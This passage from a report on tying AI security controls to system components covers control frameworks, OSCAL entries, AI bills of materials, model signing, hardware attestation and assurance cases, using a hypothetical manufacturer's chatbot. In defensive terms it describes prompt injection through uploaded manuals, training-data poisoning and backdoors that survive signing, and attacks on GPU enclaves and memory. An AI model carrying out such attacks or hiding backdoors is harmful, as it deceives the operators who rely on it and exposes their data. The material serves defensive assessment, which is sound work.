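The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* lists cloud service providers, model providers, orchestrated service providers and application providers as the four kinds of organisation that may own or share a control. An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a business's other systems, according to the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*. Application providers build the product that people use. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*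 (2026) advise them to focus their risk-based audits on integration security, input and output checks, and user protection.

The two schemes would divide the manufacturer's system like this:

| Component | Who supplies it | Role in SAIF | Role in the AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Outside developer | Model creator | Model provider |
| Fine-tuning data | Manufacturer | Model creator | Closest to model provider, though the manufacturer distributes no model |
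| Retrieval index | Manufacturer | Model consumer | Orchestrated service provider or application provider |
| Chat application | Manufacturer | Model consumer | Application provider |
| GPU servers | Cloud provider | None | Cloud service provider |

The manufacturer has up to three roles in the matrix, so it would have to combine several sets of guidance. Its plan should name teams as well as roles, because "application provider" could mean the chat team, the manuals team or the whole company.

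CoSAI's framework has a stricter rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. A hybrid control can still meet this rule if it involves two components, each with one accountable party. For encryption, the provider would be accountable for the storage service and the manufacturer for the key permissions.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack that gets past a chatbot's filters and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds four parties accountable:

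- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' processes apart, which limits the damage.
- The application developer answers for the filters and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and planning for incidents.

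If a technician extracted injury reports from the manufacturer's chat application this way, the manufacturer would be both the application developer and the deploying organisation, so it would be responsible for most of the repairs. CoSAI's division helps because it replaces an argument about blame with a list of things to fix. It is less useful for getting repairs from the base model's developer, because open licences commonly disclaim liability and a company that downloads a free model may have no contract under which to demand a repair.

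### How OSCAL records a control

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's machine-readable format for security documents. Iorga and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* that it covers control catalogues, baselines, system security plans, assessment plans and results, and lists of faults to fix. Users can write the same content in any of three common file formats and convert between them without losing data. A vendor can also publish a "component definition" that describes the controls in its product, and customers can reuse it in their own plans.

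In July 2024, the White House budget office gave US agencies two years to ensure their compliance tools could produce and read security packages in OSCAL or a successor format. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs was the first agency to submit a security plan in OSCAL, well before the deadline.

An OSCAL security plan lists the system's components and gives each a unique identifier. Under each control, the author then writes at least one "by-component" entry. NIST's *System Security Plan Model v1.1.0 XML Format Index* defines what an entry can contain:

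- **Component identifier:** which component implements the control.
- **Implementation statement:** a description of how it does so.
- **Implementation status:** implemented, partial, planned, alternative or not applicable.
- **Parameter values:** the organisation's answers to the blanks in the control, for this component.
- **Responsible role:** who has the job, such as the asset's owner or administrator.

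Four more fields connect a supplier's plan to its customer's. *OSCAL Leveraged Authorizations* (Ruf, 2020) describes two relationships. The customer's system may inherit a control from the supplier's system, or the supplier may pass responsibility for a control to the customer. A control is hybrid if both apply to it.

| In the supplier's plan | In the customer's plan |
|---|---|
| Provided: what customers can inherit | Inherited: what this customer relies on |
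| Responsibility: what customers must do themselves | Satisfied: how this customer does it |

The entries refer to each other by identifier, so software can compare them and list the responsibilities that the cloud provider passes to the manufacturer but the manufacturer has not yet marked as satisfied. This works only if the provider shares its entries in OSCAL. If it supplies a PDF, somebody has to read it and copy out the responsibilities.

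### An entry for the fine-tuned weights

The manufacturer might record the encryption of its fine-tuned weights as follows. The details are invented, and a real file would use long identifiers instead of names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Protection of information at rest, cryptographic protection (SC-28(1)) |
| Component | Model storage volume |
| Parameter: information to protect | Fine-tuned weights and all checkpoints |
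| Parameter: components or media | Model storage volume and its nightly backups |
| Implementation statement | The volume encrypts everything that the fine-tuning job writes to it. Only the fine-tuning job, the chat application and two engineers can use the key. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory while the model runs. |
| Status | Partial: the March and April backups are still unencrypted, and the platform team will replace them by 30 June |
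| Origin | Inherited; system-specific |
| Inherited | The cloud provider's storage service performs the encryption and stores the key |
| Responsibility satisfied | The provider leaves key permissions to its customers. The platform team grants them and reviews them every three months. |
| Responsible role | Asset owner: head of the platform team |

An assessor could test nearly every line, for example by trying to use the key from a technician's account. The entry also lists two limits that "we encrypt data at rest" would omit. Some backups are still readable, and disk encryption does not protect against an attack on GPU memory.

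The component field contains the storage volume because OSCAL uses this field for the component that implements the control, and the volume encrypts the weights file. Someone who searches the plan for controls on the weights could therefore miss this entry. The manufacturer can avoid this by also listing the weights as a component and adding a "depends-on" link from the weights to the volume.

OSCAL has no single value for a hybrid control, so the invented entry gives two origins. The plan could instead have separate entries for the storage service and the key permissions, each with its own origin. This takes longer to write but more closely follows CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component.

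### What a valid OSCAL file can leave out

The format requires an implementation statement, but the status and the responsible role are optional, so a file can pass an automatic format check without naming an owner for any control.

OSCAL's 14 predefined component types also include "this-system", for the system as a whole. It has legitimate uses, such as recording a policy that covers the whole system. But an author in a hurry could attach every control to it and meet the requirement for a by-component entry without showing which part of the system implements each control.

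None of the predefined types is for models or datasets. NIST allows organisations to define their own, so the manufacturer could create "model-weights" and "training-data". Another company's software might not recognise these names, which weakens one of the main arguments for a shared format. An agreed list of AI component types would be a small addition and would also help with NIST's overlays.

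Iorga and Nguyen report that NIST is working on a separate OSCAL model for shared responsibility, which could make it easier for a cloud provider to publish customers' duties without publishing the rest of its plan. The existing format already has an "export" section for information that a supplier intends for outsiders.

### Bills of materials for AI

A security plan can cover only the components its authors know about, and a bill of materials helps them find the rest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes one as a nested inventory, because each part of a product may contain further parts. For example, the manufacturer's chat application might use a search library that depends on 30 other packages, and a fault in any of them could affect the application.

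The two dominant formats for listing a system's components are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Version 3 of SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets. The AI profile has fields for a model's type, hyperparameters, training and known limitations. The dataset profile covers the data's collection, processing and known biases, and whether the data include sensitive personal information. CycloneDX lets an author list models and datasets as components and attach a model card to a model.

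In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of 50 elements that an AI bill of materials should contain, grouped into seven clusters (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

| Cluster | Elements | What the manufacturer might record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The components and how data moves between them |
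| Models | 13 | The base model's producer, version and checksum; the fact that the fine-tuned model derives from it |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin of the maintenance records and the fact that some describe injuries |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Firmware, libraries and a link to a separate hardware inventory, if one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, a policy link and known vulnerabilities |
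| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests; uptime |

The elements add to the general ones for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The G7 list covers hardware better than most of the catalogues because it names firmware and specialised AI chips. It also handles missing information sensibly. Anyone compiling an inventory who cannot obtain a model file to calculate its checksum should record the value as unknown.

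An inventory like this does not show that anyone protects the components it lists. The manufacturer's inventory could give the right checksum for the fine-tuned weights and correctly state that the training data included injury reports, even if every employee could copy the weights from a shared folder. The checksum would not reveal a theft, because it would match the stolen copy as well as the original.

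The G7 list includes an element for security controls, and its examples include encryption, access controls and defences against prompt injection. But this element describes the AI model or system, and no field connects a control to a particular component. An author could enter "encryption" without saying whether it covers the weights, the maintenance records or the logs. CycloneDX offers somewhat more, because since version 1.6 it has allowed users to attach claims and evidence to individual components. Iorga and Nguyen rate its coverage of security controls as "limited" and suggest linking bills of materials to OSCAL files, which can hold the control entries.

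The bill of materials supplies a list of components that software can keep up to date, and the security plan supplies the controls and owners. If both use the same identifiers, a simple comparison will find any component that has no entry in the plan. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a bill of materials insufficient by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. With those connections, when researchers find a flaw in the library that loads the weights, the manufacturer could learn within minutes whether it uses the affected version.

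### Security fields in model cards and datasheets

A company that downloads a model is more likely to receive a model card than an OSCAL file. As Appel notes, the original model card has nine sections, but none is specifically for security. Security fits only indirectly, among the risks and harms under "ethical considerations".

Appel proposes a tenth section with five parts:

| Part | What the author would record |
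|---|---|
| Risk analysis | How sensitive the data is, how many people have access to the model, and what an attacker could gain |
| Training and evaluation data | Where the data came from, and whether anyone cleaned it or trained the model to resist attacks |
| Model security | Defences applied to the model itself, such as inspection for tampering, and any watermark |
| Stealing and inference attacks | Limits on queries, monitoring of users, login requirements and secure storage |
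| Security testing | Whether anyone has tried to break in, and the results |

Datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets, also lack a security section but need fewer changes, because they already include questions about sensitive data, processing and access. Appel would add questions on whether the dataset's purpose makes it a more likely target, whether its creators took measures against attacks, whether anyone has successfully attacked it before, and whether it will get security updates.

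These fields would have helped the manufacturer choose its base model. The question about past attacks is especially useful because a buyer has few other ways to learn about them. But the section on stealing and inference attacks is written for an author who also runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit queries to copies on other people's servers, so the manufacturer would have to fill in this section for its own deployment. Columns for the component and its owner would make this clear.

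Nobody has shown that the new fields make systems safer. Appel suggests testing this by attacking systems documented with and without the fields and comparing the results. The test would have to account for differences between developers, because teams that fill in security sections may be more careful in general.

One of Appel's two objections to the proposal is that a published security section could help attackers. How much it would help depends on the details it includes. The exact query limit would show someone trying to extract the model how slowly to proceed, and a description of the data filter would help someone trying to poison the data write text that passes it. The date of the last penetration test would be of little use to either attacker.

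Security engineers traditionally answer that a good system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, as long as the keys are secret. This argument is strong for encryption but weaker for many machine learning defences, which have no security proofs and may fail once an attacker can study them. A developer therefore has better reason to withhold the settings of a poisoning filter than the name of an encryption algorithm.

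The other objection is that authors may not have the information, and might leave the section incomplete or fill it with errors. This is likely. The manufacturer could not describe how the base model's developer screened its web pages, and an employee facing a compulsory box might guess. Allowing "unknown" as an answer, as the G7 list does for checksums, makes guessing much less tempting. Readers can also treat a model card with "unknown" beside every question about training data as a warning.

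Appel also concedes that many developers do not complete the existing sections, which may be the largest problem. A longer form will not change that unless customers or regulators insist that developers complete it.

### Restricted annexes

A developer could address the disclosure problem by splitting the document. The public part would name each component, the type of control on it, the owner and the date of the last assessment. A restricted annex would hold the settings, thresholds and test results, and the developer would show it to assessors and to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Security agencies already mark documents to show how widely readers may share them. For example, CISA's guidance on bills of materials is marked TLP:CLEAR, which permits unrestricted sharing.

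For the manufacturer's encryption entry, the public part might read "fine-tuned weights: encrypted in storage; owner: platform team; last assessed in May". The annex would list which accounts can use the key and which backups are still unencrypted, since both details would help a thief.

A developer could publish an impressive summary supported by little evidence in the annex, and readers who cannot see the annex would not know. An independent assessor can read the annex and confirm whether the summary is fair. The developer can also publish a checksum of the annex so that anyone who later receives it can tell whether it is the same version, although the checksum would not show that the contents are true.

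The arrangement suits a cloud provider better than the developer of an open-weight model. A provider has contracts with its customers and can add a confidentiality clause. Thousands of strangers may download an open model, and an annex shared with all of them would not stay confidential. The manufacturer would probably see only the public part for its base model, so that part has to be good enough to use on its own. An annex also does not help an author who lacks the information.

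### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this documentation compulsory. Its main security and documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The manufacturer's chat application would probably not be high-risk unless it became part of a machine's safety functions.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

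- data poisoning, which targets the training dataset
- model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model

Under Annex IV, providers' technical documentation must describe the system's architecture, how its software components build on each other, the hardware it will run on, and any pre-trained systems from third parties. It must cover the training data, including its origin and how providers selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also describe the "cybersecurity measures put in place".

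Together, these provisions list many of the components that a mapping would need, but Annex IV does not require providers to match each measure to a component or to name its owner. A provider could describe the architecture in detail, write one general paragraph on cybersecurity, and appear to have filled in every heading. An authority checking compliance with Article 15 would then have to ask what protects the training data in particular. A provider that keeps an entry for each component could answer immediately.

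Providers prepare this documentation for authorities and assessment bodies and need not publish it, so it is closer to a restricted annex than to a model card. The risk that attackers will read it is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out details.

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so it does name two components in this case. Developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical information to companies that build on their models, but the Act exempts many free and open-source models without systemic risk. The manufacturer's base model may be exempt, in which case this duty would not give the manufacturer any information beyond the model card.

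The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For high-risk systems, the 2024 text set a date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Many older guides give only the original dates, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a more reliable source for providers checking their deadline.

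The G7's list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help organisations meet at least some obligations under the Act. It would help most with the descriptions of models, datasets and architecture that Annex IV requires. A provider would still have to document the cybersecurity measures that protect each of these components.

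## Evidence that a control works, and the argument built on it

An entry in a security plan is only a claim until someone checks it. If the entry says that the manufacturer's fine-tuned weights are encrypted, an assessor has to find out whether the encryption exists, whether it operates on those weights, and whether it stops the attack.

Evidence that a control is available doesn't show that it is switched on everywhere it is needed or that it stops a given attack. The cloud provider's storage service may offer encryption, but an engineer may have switched it on for the finished weights and forgotten the checkpoints. Even if encryption covers both, a thief who takes over the chat application's account can read the weights, because that account has permission to use the key.

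Under NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, assessors check whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome, the same criteria NIST uses to define assurance. Whoever wrote the security plan decides which component this test applies to. If the plan specifies only that stored data will be encrypted, an assessor could pass the control after checking one disk.

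### Examination, interviews and tests

NIST gives assessors three methods, which *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* defines.

| Method | What the assessor does | Example for the encrypted weights | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reviews documents, mechanisms or activities | Reads the storage volume's settings | A setting that does not have the effect its name suggests |
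| Interview | Talks to staff | Asks the platform team where it keeps copies of the weights | Anything the staff do not know or have forgotten |
| Test | Operates a mechanism under set conditions and compares the result with the expected one | Tries to use the key from a technician's account | Accounts and attacks that the assessor did not try |

Examination is often enough to show that a control exists, and the settings of the right component are good evidence that it operates there. Showing that it stops an attack usually takes a test. Interviews, including those that use SAFE-AI's scripted questions, are weak evidence on their own but useful for finding components missing from the documents. For example, an engineer may mention a copy of the weights on a laptop.

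Assessors also choose how much to check. At the basic level of coverage, NIST has them check a representative sample of each type of item. This is reasonable for 200 identical laptops but risky for storage volumes, since the only volume that holds checkpoints may not be in the sample.

### Provenance records for data

The best evidence about a dataset is usually a record of where it came from and what people did to it. CoSAI recommends a manifest that lists:

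- each source, with its exact version
- the place the data came from, such as a web address or a data broker
- checksums of the contents
- statistics such as the number of tokens
- every change that engineers made before training

It also recommends a tamper-evident record of the mixture, meaning the share of training examples from each source. Someone who raised the share of forum posts from 5% to 50% could bias a model without editing any posts.

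The manufacturer's manifest could identify the database export used for fine-tuning and the script that removed technicians' names from it. An assessor could then run the script on the export and check whether the result matches the checksum of the fine-tuning dataset. A match would be strong evidence that the company trained on the data it approved.

The manifest would not show that the data was accurate. If a technician entered a false bolt tension before the export, the manifest would record the dataset with the false value in it. To find the false value, the assessor would need someone who knows the correct tension.

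### Signatures for models

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to add a digital signature to a model, which may consist of many files:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A hash is a short value that changes if the file changes.
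2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
5. The recipient's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

The manifest for files f₁ to fₙ is M = (H(f₁), …, H(fₙ)), where H is the hash function, and the signature is s = Sign(private key, M). Verification succeeds only if s is valid for M and every file the recipient holds matches its hash in M.

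A signature is better than a checksum on a web page, because an intruder who controls the page can replace both the model and its checksum. The intruder would need the private key to forge a signature. But anyone can create a key and sign a tampered model with it, so the recipient must also check whose signature it is. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the signer's expected identity. The manufacturer should record both the identity it expected and that the check succeeded.

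A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that entered during training. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data, and the developer unknowingly signs weights that contain the resulting backdoor. Every customer's check then succeeds because the customer has exactly the file that the developer signed, and the signature protects the weights only from changes made after signing.

CoSAI also recommends signing checkpoints and verifying each one before the next stage of training. This starts the protection earlier and would reveal if someone swapped a checkpoint overnight, but the first checkpoint already reflects the training data.

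In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that a signature on a stored model doesn't cover where its training data came from or what the model outputs, and proposes a chain of signatures from the data to each answer. Such a chain would help investigators trace a bad answer to a dataset, but they would still have to find the poisoned entries in it.

Signing has become easier for model publishers. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, have integrated the signing standard. If the manufacturer's base model has no signature, a checksum from a separate trusted source is the next best evidence.

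### Attacking the deployed system

The manufacturer needs adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, to show how the finished application responds to an attack. Signatures and provenance records cannot show this. Testers could hide an instruction in a test manual, upload the manual by the normal route, ask questions that retrieve it, and count how often the application follows the instruction. Repeating the test with the input filter switched off would show how much the filter contributes.

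A test in which no attack succeeds is stronger evidence when it includes more attempts. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate p that is plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 attempts, p is about 1%. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The test also needs protection. CoSAI counts evaluation code and benchmark data as part of the supply chain, since someone who can edit them could get a compromised model approved.

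### A measured example: pedestrian detection

In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested, with and without defences, a vision system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They used 2,975 street images for training and 500 for validation, and tried three attacks. In data poisoning, they altered the labels of about 10% of the training data so that the model would mistake objects such as trees for people. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

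The table shows the miss rate for reasonably visible pedestrians, averaged over several settings for how many false alarms to tolerate.

| Attack | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Data poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Data poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped most against combined attacks and made the system slightly worse when it was not under attack. They also increased the average time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time.

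Stronger defences require more training and raise the miss rate. Without defences, training settled after 290 passes through the data, at a miss rate of 11.3%. With the strongest setting compared for adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, it settled after 450 passes, at a miss rate of 23.65%.

Zhang and colleagues propose ten controls for the system, including encryption, access control and audit logs, but the experiments test only two of them, adversarial training and input validation. The results therefore don't show whether the other eight work.

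Even the evidence for input validation is doubtful. The proposed control is supposed to detect and reject malicious data before the system processes it. In the experiments, the researchers represented it with CutMix, which pastes together pieces of different training images, and early stopping, which ends training when results stop improving. Both may reduce the effect of poisoned data, but neither rejects any data, so an assurance document that cited these figures for input validation would credit the wrong mechanism.

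A pass mark can be just as ambiguous. The security policy that Zhang and colleagues propose requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under attack. If performance means 100% minus the miss rate, the defended model keeps 94% of the undefended baseline under FGSM and passes easily. Yet the share of pedestrians missed rises by about half, from 9.9% to 14.9%. A security plan should therefore define the performance measure as well as the threshold.

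### Attestation for GPU servers

Hardware attestation is meant to let the manufacturer, which cannot visit its provider's data centre, check remotely what is running on the GPU servers. Each processor contains a private key that the chipmaker has certified. When protected software starts, the processor records a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a report containing the measurement. The manufacturer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If both are correct, it can release a secret, such as the key that decrypts the fine-tuned weights, to that machine only.

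The protected software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware encrypts the memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Intel and AMD offer these environments on server processors, and NVIDIA offers them on GPUs. They are supposed to protect the customer's data even from an intruder who controls the host's operating system.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a physical attack on this technology, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption was deterministic, repeated data could produce repeated patterns, which let them recover attestation keys. They could then sign false reports for a machine with no protection, and they also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Their equipment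 cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

The attacked server had a fully trusted, up-to-date status, so a customer who checked for missing updates would have found nothing wrong. A valid attestation report shows that someone signed it with a genuine key, but it is evidence of what is running on the server only if nobody has stolen that key.

Intel said in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

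In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". According to Chuang and colleagues, chipmakers designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but many customers use them to avoid trusting the operator.

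The attestation reports are still useful if the manufacturer is worried about remote intruders, who cannot install the device. If it is worried about the provider's own staff, it needs other evidence as well. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from processors known to be in one. They expect the weakness to last, because Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

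Some attacks need no extra hardware. Intel's *TDXRay* notice (April 2026) concerns research in which a malicious cloud host infers sensitive data from cache behaviour and timing. Intel says software inside the protected environment can prevent this if its developers follow the company's guidance, so the protection is a hybrid control.

### Grading the evidence

A supplier's promise should count for less than a verified signature, but a plan could record both as "provenance: yes". *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* has a four-level scale for each of 62 controls.

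| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
| Weight encryption | Plaintext | Ad hoc | At rest only | End to end, with keys in a hardware security module |
| Penetration testing | None | One-off | Periodic | Annual, with verified fixes |

The framework then uses the scores to rate how feasible each attack in ATLAS would be. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, while others can substitute for each other. The strength of the defence is

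min(lowest mandatory score, highest substitute score)

so excellent encryption cannot make up for missing access control if both are mandatory. If any core defence against an attack scores 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating.

The researchers applied the framework to five open-source AI projects, using only the 15 controls for which a public code repository could contain evidence, which excluded model provenance. They calculated that top scores on up to eight controls would improve the overall ratings but leave every project with at least one attack at the highest feasibility. When they added a software bill of materials and automatic code scanning to copies of two projects, the rating changed for only one of 54 attacks in each.

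Scoring still takes judgement. Two assessors independently scored two of the projects, and they gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time. One assessor gave KServe, a tool for running models, 0 for vulnerability scanning, while the other gave it 2. Disagreements were most common where the documentation described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it.

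The researchers also used a formal checker to prove that the rules always produce a rating and that a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. This makes the calculation reliable, but a rating can still be wrong if the scores used to calculate it are wrong. For access control, the accepted evidence was a project's own documentation, so a project could score well for describing a control that it had configured badly.

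The scale would be most useful to the manufacturer if each component had its own score. The manufacturer's fine-tuned weights might score 2 for encryption while the old backups score 0, and a single score for the whole system would hide the backups' 0.

### Certificates and their scope

A supplier may offer a certificate or an auditor's report instead of detailed evidence. Common examples are an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report.

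ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct problems. The certificate covers this management system and does not establish that a particular model resists attack.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls. It always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type 2 report is therefore better evidence that a control operates, although the auditor does not normally test the controls by trying to steal the model's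 weights.

In both cases the organisation defines the scope, and a component can fall outside it in several ways:

- **The service is missing.** A cloud provider's SOC 2 report may cover ordinary servers and storage but not its newer GPU service.
- **A subcontractor is missing.** A SOC 2 report can exclude the controls of the companies that a supplier depends on. The vendor of a chat filter could have a good report that leaves out the data centre where the filter runs.
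- **The customer has to act.** SOC 2 reports often list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of former employees.
- **A department is missing.** The manufacturer could certify the team that runs the chat application to ISO/IEC 42001 while another department does the fine-tuning.

The documents normally disclose these exclusions, but a salesperson may omit them by shortening the report to "we are SOC 2 compliant". The manufacturer should therefore ask for the full report and compare its system description with the component list. For ISO/IEC 42001, it should ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation chose and its reasons for leaving others out.

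### Building an assurance case

An assurance case begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, explains why these support the main one, and cites evidence for each.

The method is well established in safety engineering. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply it to robots such as underwater vehicles in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide a safety target for the whole vehicle into requirements for its machine learning component, then estimate the probability that the component misclassifies a random input from its expected use. This probability is less useful in security because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds the one input in a million on which a model fails may be able to cause the failure every time by reusing that input.

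Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that "the fine-tuned weights have not been altered". It first has to specify which copy it means and since when. Let W₀ be the weights that the platform team approved on 3 May, Wₛ the copy in storage and Wₘ the copy in GPU memory. The claim is that Wₘ = W₀ whenever a technician asks a question, which follows if Wₛ = W₀ and Wₘ = Wₛ.

| Part of the system | Sub-claim | Evidence |
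|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tuning started from the developer's published release | A signature check against the developer's identity |
| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning used only the approved maintenance records | The provenance manifest and a recalculated checksum |
| Stored weights | The stored file is the one the platform team signed | A signature check and the storage log |
| Retrieval index | The index software cannot change the weights | A failed attempt to do so from its account |
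| Chat application | The application can read the weights but not change them | A failed attempt to do so from its account |
| GPU servers | Nobody can change the weights in memory | An attestation report, the card models and the memory settings |
| Interfaces | Each component receives exactly what the previous one sent | A hash check whenever software copies or loads the weights |

The claims about the base model and the data establish what the approved weights were made from. The other claims support the argument that the weights have not changed since approval. The row for interfaces is necessary because secure components can still form an insecure system.

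### Attacking the case

A good reviewer now tries to make the main claim false while leaving the evidence intact.

**The weights could already have been bad when the team approved them.** If the base model's training data contained a backdoor, W₀ contains it. The claim is still true, because nobody has altered the weights since 3 May, but an executive could easily read it as a promise that the model is safe. The case should state that it does not cover poisoning before approval.

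Two engineers can replace the fine-tuned weights. If either can also use the signing key, that engineer could install an altered model and sign it, and the signature check would still pass. Someone else should hold the key, and the assurance case should cite the key's permissions as evidence of this.

If the application verifies the file and then opens it again to load it, an attacker with access to the storage volume could swap the file in between. The hash check therefore has to cover the same bytes that the application loads.

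**The weights change in memory.** This attack weakens the assurance case the most, because checks on the stored file cannot detect it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two independent teams used memory faults in NVIDIA cards to take full control of the host machine. Their attacks required the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default. An attacker with this control could change both the weights and the software that checks them.

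The manufacturer could ask the provider to switch on the IOMMU and error correction, but researchers have since defeated each of these protections on some cards. The sub-claim about GPU servers therefore needs evidence that the cards in use resist the published attacks, or that no untrusted customer shares those cards.

An attestation report could be false because someone with physical access to the server extracted its key. The assurance case then depends on the provider's physical security. The best available evidence of that may be a SOC 2 report, provided its scope includes the data centre that houses the server.

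An attacker could change the model's behavior without changing the weights file that the team signed, by loading an extra adapter or editing the system prompt. The main claim would still hold, but it is less reassuring than it first appeared.

After this review, the manufacturer could defend a narrower claim that an authorising official can rely on: "Each time the chat application has loaded the fine-tuned weights since 3 May, they have matched the version that the platform team signed." The manufacturer could list changes to the weights in memory and poisoning before approval as open risks.

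### How well assurance cases work in practice

Carmakers have some of the most relevant experience because the international vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires security assurance cases. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) studied their use with vehicle manufacturers and a large medical device maker. Mohamad identified 13 usage scenarios in the car industry and 17 use cases at the medical company.

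Mohamad reviewed the literature and found many ways to build a security case, but none that adequately met industry's needs, and little on how to check the quality of a finished case. Such checks matter because a weak argument can look thorough when it is presented in a neat diagram with references.

The main difficulties with evidence were organisational. Companies mostly left security evidence to individual teams, with no overall system for managing it. In the manufacturer's example, the platform team would hold the signature checks, the records team the data manifest and the purchasing department the provider's SOC 2 report. Unless one person is responsible for the whole case, nobody may notice that the report expired in June or that a new adapter has made the signature checks outdated.

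Mohamad's own method, CASCADE, starts from the assets that need protection, which suits a plan that already lists components. It also includes quality checks in the case itself. Security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer judged that it would fit their development process, and the study at the medical company found that it could be useful there with some changes. These findings show whether companies can use the method, not whether products with an assurance case suffer fewer successful attacks. Testing that would require comparing similar products with and without an assurance case over several years.

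## Gaps when controls are not tied to components

The manufacturer could defend a claim about its fine-tuned weights because each piece of evidence concerned a particular component. Security plans also contain entries that name no component, such as "event logging: implemented". Such an entry can be true even if part of the system has no protection. The result is a coverage gap, meaning that a component is exposed to a threat and the documents show no control against it that is located at that component, has an owner and is supported by evidence.

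### Seven kinds of gap

An assessor can find gaps by taking one component and one threat to it, then answering seven questions in order to see which is the first with the answer "no".

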